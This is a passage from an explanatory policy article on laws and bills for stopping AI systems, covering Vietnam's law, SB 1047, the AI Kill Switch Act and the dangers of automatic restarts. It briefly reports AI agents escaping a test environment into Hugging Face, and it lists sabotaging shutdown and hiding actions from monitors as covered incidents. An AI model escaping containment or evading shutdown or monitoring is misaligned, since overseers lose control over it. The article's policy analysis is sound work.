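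Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law surveyed. But because the main trigger is a serious incident, a stop will often come after the harm has occurred.

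### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A full shutdown covered the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people held. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too, which is a more direct requirement on the people who run the servers than any law in force imposes.

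The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off all or particular users, and shut the system down.

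After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance itself, for example through an inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to 20 million dollars a day.

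Covered incidents include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes 100 million dollars in damage. Wrong refunds would fall far short of this. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The incident that helped prompt the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, happened during a test, but the agents had left the environment meant to contain them. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the bill would cover it.

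The U.S. House of Representatives records the bill's introduction on 23 July 2026. The bill went to a subcommittee and has not become law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), its sponsor, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, it will lapse in early January 2027 and someone will have to reintroduce it. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes a supporter who hopes the incoming Democratic majorities will advance it.

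Other members of Congress have their own versions. McEachran describes two House bills from September 2026, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported plans for a Senate bill that month but gave no timetable for a vote.

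### Would any of these laws forbid an automatic restart?

None of these laws and bills mentions automatic restarts. The middle column of the table is an interpretation of their wording.

| Law or bill | Would a restart soon after the halt violate it? | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define how long a halt must last | None |
| EU, Article 26(5) | Probably, because the deployer must suspend use | None |
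| Korea, emergency shutdown | Probably, while the danger continues | None |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Probably, during a suspension | Authorities may require a reassessment, but the law doesn't make a restart depend on the result |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear, because it required the ability to shut down | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Probably, while an order is in effect | None |

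The two EU duties fall on different companies, which could leave a gap. A provider might supply a stop button that reliably ends the agent program, and the deployer might run that program under a restart policy of "Always". The button would work in the provider's tests, but in the deployer's system the program would return within seconds. If the deployer had a legal duty to suspend the system, it would have to change the desired state as well as press the button.

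The AI Kill Switch Act tells the department to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital might need this kind of failover, but if the backup has the same fault, the harm continues. Something similar happened at Knight Capital, where returning to older code spread the faulty trading program to every server.

California's PAUSE Act, which also failed to become law, had a clearer condition for resuming. If a chatbot user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The stop would have applied only to that user's conversation.

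Aviation has the most complete procedure. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but let planes already in the air land as planned. The order had no end date. The agency lifted it in November 2020 and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The planes could return once the danger was removed, even if the accident investigation was not complete.

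A restart policy does the opposite, returning a program to service without any evidence that someone has fixed it. The retailer could follow the aviation model by keeping the replica count at zero until one engineer has corrected the fault and another has tested the correction on sample refunds. It wouldn't have to wait for a full explanation of what went wrong.

### Control split among developer, deployer and cloud provider

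Even a well-written order has to reach a company that can carry it out. The retailer is likely to notice wrong refunds first, and it controls the payment account. The model's developer may know that the same fault affects other customers, but it can't see the retailer's queue. The cloud provider can switch off the machines without knowing what the agent is doing on them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the legal provider, even if the original developer still runs the model. A provider's duties can therefore fall on the company less able to fulfil them. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, but it doesn't settle what they owe each other when someone has to stop the system.

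Preserving evidence is also a shared task. The AI Kill Switch Act would protect the model company's weights and telemetry, but the retailer holds the list of customers the agent had paid. A contract between the retailer and its suppliers can fill some of these gaps by specifying whom to call at night, how quickly they must act, which records each company will keep, and who has to approve a restart.

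Voluntary cooperation has limits, though. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Should governments be able to order a stop?

This lack of authority is one of the better arguments for giving public officials the power to order a stop. An official could order several companies to act at once, including one that would rather keep earning money from the system. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic justify mandatory federal standards. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test continue supports this up to a point, since a company can misjudge its own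 system. But no official knew about the test, so the power to order a stop would not have helped unless the company also had to report problems quickly.

A government can also be wrong, and its mistakes affect more people. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the department issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The Anthropic withdrawal was shorter, but it was similarly broad and also lacked public evidence.

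Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the power to shut down AI, what they would shut off and when it would be justified. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the objection that the government would still depend on companies to carry out its orders. Giving more people authority to stop a system also increases the number of people an attacker can impersonate.

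Most of the gaps that Perez found for autonomous systems were technical (30 of 35), so legal authority may not be the main thing missing for agents. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so this is limited evidence about agents like the retailer's. It still suggests that a duty to build and test a working stop should come before, or at least alongside, a power to order one.

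Perez recommends both, and would extend the power to cloud providers, model hosts and tool gateways. An order would have to address serious and imminent harm, identify the activity to stop, give reasons, allow prompt review, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. It would also have to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. These limits address much of the objection to giving a public agency this power, although they would not help an agency that lacks the expertise to recognise a dangerous system.

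The conditions for resuming matter especially when an order expires. Suppose a cloud provider has blocked the refund agent's machines and lifts the block when the order ends at midnight. If the desired state is still ten replicas, the orchestrator could start all ten before anyone checks whether the fault is fixed.
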